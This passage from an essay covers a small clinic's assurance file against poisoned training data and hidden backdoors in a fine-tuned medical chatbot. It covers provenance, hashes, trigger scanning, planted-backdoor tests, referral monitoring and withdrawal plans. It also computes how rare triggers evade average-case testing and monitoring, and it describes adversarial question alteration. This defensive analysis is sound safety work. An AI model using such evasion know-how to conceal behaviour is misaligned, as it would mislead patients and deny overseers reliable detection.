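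The same applies to a clinic that adapts a general open-weight model. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. EU device law lets health institutions make devices for their own patients under lighter requirements, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.

The regulatory status of such models is less settled in the US. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use, rather than regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. Such rules might not suit a small clinic with one contractor, which has far fewer people to check a model.

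In all these cases, most of the responsibility falls on the organisation that offers the chatbot to patients, even if it does not understand how the model works. A clinic that hires a contractor should therefore specify in the contract who keeps the training data, who retests the chatbot and who pays if it has to be withdrawn.

### An assurance file for one clinic

Tarn Street Clinic, an invented practice, wants a chatbot to use when it is closed. A contractor has fine-tuned a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 dialogues from AI-Medical-Chatbot. The chatbot explains symptoms and gives advice on how soon to see a doctor, but it doesn't name prescription drugs. The clinic expects 2,000 conversations a month, roughly 80 of them about eyes.

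The file's main claim is that poisoned training data is unlikely to cause serious harm to patients who use the chatbot for this purpose. Each item in the file supports a smaller claim and leaves some doubt, which the clinic should write down beside that item.

| Item in the file | Claim it supports | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the base model: maker, version, download page and date | The clinic knows whose model it uses | The clinic can't inspect the pretraining data |
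| Origin of the dialogues: dataset version, earlier sources, how the contractor chose the 20,000 | The dialogues probably come from two known websites | Single records have no author or web address |
| Hashes of the model, data and adapter | The files in use are the ones the team checked | The original files may already have contained the poison |
| Data screening: counts of every clinic, drug and link, reviewed by a doctor | No name is common without a good reason | Some poisoned replies steer patients without naming anything |
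| Comparison with the base model on 40 subjects | Fine-tuning added no strong preference on these subjects | The base model may have the same backdoor, or the questions may miss the trigger |
| Trigger search with a published scanner | The scanner found no fixed trigger phrase | Nobody has shown that scanners find everyday medical triggers |
| Referral control: a vetted directory | Patients see only approved clinics and links | The medical advice itself may be harmful |
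| Monitoring of recommendations | The clinic will notice a large shift within a month | Small shifts and rare triggers stay hidden |
| Retesting after every update | The evidence applies to the version patients use | Repeated tests have the same blind spots |
| Withdrawal plan | The clinic can stop the chatbot quickly and trace affected patients | Someone has to notice the problem first |

The hashes should cover the dialogues twice, as downloaded and after cleaning, because the contractor's cleaning script could add or remove records. The clinic should also hash the standing instructions and the directory, since a change to either can alter what patients read.

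A clean result from the data screening, model comparison and trigger search means little unless these checks can find a real backdoor. To test this, the clinic could ask a specialist to prepare copies of the chatbot with a harmless hidden behaviour, such as recommending a clinic that doesn't exist, and have its testers look for it without knowing the trigger. Even if they find it in ten out of ten test copies, the clinic can be 95% confident only that the checks catch at least 74% of backdoors of that kind. The clinic also has to keep the test copies away from patients and delete them afterwards.

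Monitoring is harder for Tarn Street than for a large hospital because it has only 80 eye conversations a month. If 5% of them normally name Larkfield, Tarn Street should see about four mentions a month, with a standard deviation of about two. An alarm set at ten mentions a month would rarely go off by chance, and a backdoor that named Larkfield in 60 of the 80 conversations would trigger it within days. But a backdoor that added only four mentions a month would trigger it in fewer than three months out of ten.

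If the contractor supplied the same adapter to ten such clinics, the contractor could add up their counts. The total would normally be about 40, with a standard deviation of about six, and the weak backdoor would raise it to about 80. Small clinics that use the same chatbot therefore have a good reason to pool their counts, which they can do without sharing the conversations.

When to retest depends on what counts as an update. A new adapter counts, and so does a compressed version of the same model or a change to the standing instructions. Hall Render describes the FDA's idea of treating the pre-release tests as a baseline and repeating them after each change. Tarn Street could keep half of its questions the same for comparison and replace the other half each time, which would make a backdoor slightly less likely to go undetected in every round.

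US law also lets a device maker agree with FDA in advance on a plan for certain future changes, so that it needn't apply again for each one. If such a plan allowed monthly fine-tuning on new patient conversations, poisoned dialogues could enter the training data every month. The plan should require the developer to screen every new batch of data as carefully as the first.

The withdrawal plan names the person who can switch off the chatbot at night and the telephone line that replaces it. Restoring last month's adapter may not help, because the contractor probably trained it on much the same data. It is safer to have no chatbot until someone has found the cause. The clinic should keep copies of the suspect files because investigators will need them.

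It also has to find the affected patients. If Tarn Street deletes transcripts after 90 days and discovers that the referrals began eight months ago, it can't trace the people affected in the first five months. Keeping every transcript for years would create a privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of which providers each reply recommended, and to whom, for longer than the conversation itself.

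### Is the burden out of proportion?

A doctor at Tarn Street could fairly object that this is a lot of work to prevent an attack nobody has confirmed in a real medical chatbot, when ordinary errors are common. The untampered models in Bean and colleagues' study often chose the wrong course of action even with all the relevant facts.

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, show that models' correct answers can be fragile. When they told models that more than one option could be correct in a standard medical exam, the scores of MedGemma and two other models fell by more than 35%. They also had an automated attacker alter questions that each model had answered correctly, for up to five rounds, for example by adding distracting stories or misleading hints. The median model ended up getting 94% of these questions wrong.

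That 94% isn't an error rate for ordinary patients, because the attacker chose each change to cause a mistake and could keep trying. A model with an independent 43% chance of failing in each round would fail at least once in five rounds 94% of the time. But patients also add irrelevant details and wrong guesses, and all of these models made errors without a backdoor.

A rough calculation supports the objection. If 1% of Tarn Street's 24,000 conversations a year contain a harmful ordinary error, that makes 240. If one clinic in 1,000 has a backdoor, and it misdirects 500 patients a year, the average is half a patient per clinic. Reducing ordinary errors by just 1% would spare 2.4 patients a year at Tarn Street, nearly five times as many as eliminating backdoors would. And if the clinic gives up its chatbot because of the paperwork, some of its patients will ask a general one that no local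 doctor supervises.

This calculation is weak because the figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and the lack of confirmed cases is not strong enough evidence to replace it. The average also doesn't show whether the harm would be spread out or happen all at once. If 1,000 clinics trained their chatbots on the same public dataset, they could all be safe for years and then all have the same backdoor, with half a million patients misdirected in one year. The expected number per clinic would be the same as if the harm were spread out, but a health service would not regard the two situations as equally serious.

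A deliberate fault also escapes the tests that find ordinary errors. Average-case testing works for ordinary errors because common ones turn up often in the sample, but an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever does. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers in 4% of conversations, and a backdoor makes it give one whenever a trigger appears, which happens once in 2,000 conversations. The overall rate rises from 4% to about 4.05%. A tester would need about 2.6 million conversations with each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

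This argument justifies some extra work, but not every item in the file for every clinic. Most of the items also help against ordinary faults. A vetted directory stops the chatbot from inventing telephone numbers, and a clinic needs version records, retests and a way to switch the chatbot off whatever the cause of a fault. A program can count the clinics and links in 20,000 dialogues in a few minutes, and a doctor could review a few hundred names in an afternoon.

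Only the trigger search and the test copies serve mainly to guard against backdoors, and they need skills that a small clinic doesn't have. It would make more sense for the publishers of widely used models and adapters to do this work once and share the results, although their customers would then have to trust them. Tarn Street could reasonably leave both items out, provided it records this in its file and the chatbot keeps to its narrow purpose. If the clinic later wanted the chatbot to recommend prescription drugs, the vetted directory would no longer cover the most dangerous thing the chatbot could say, and the case for leaving out the two items would be much weaker.
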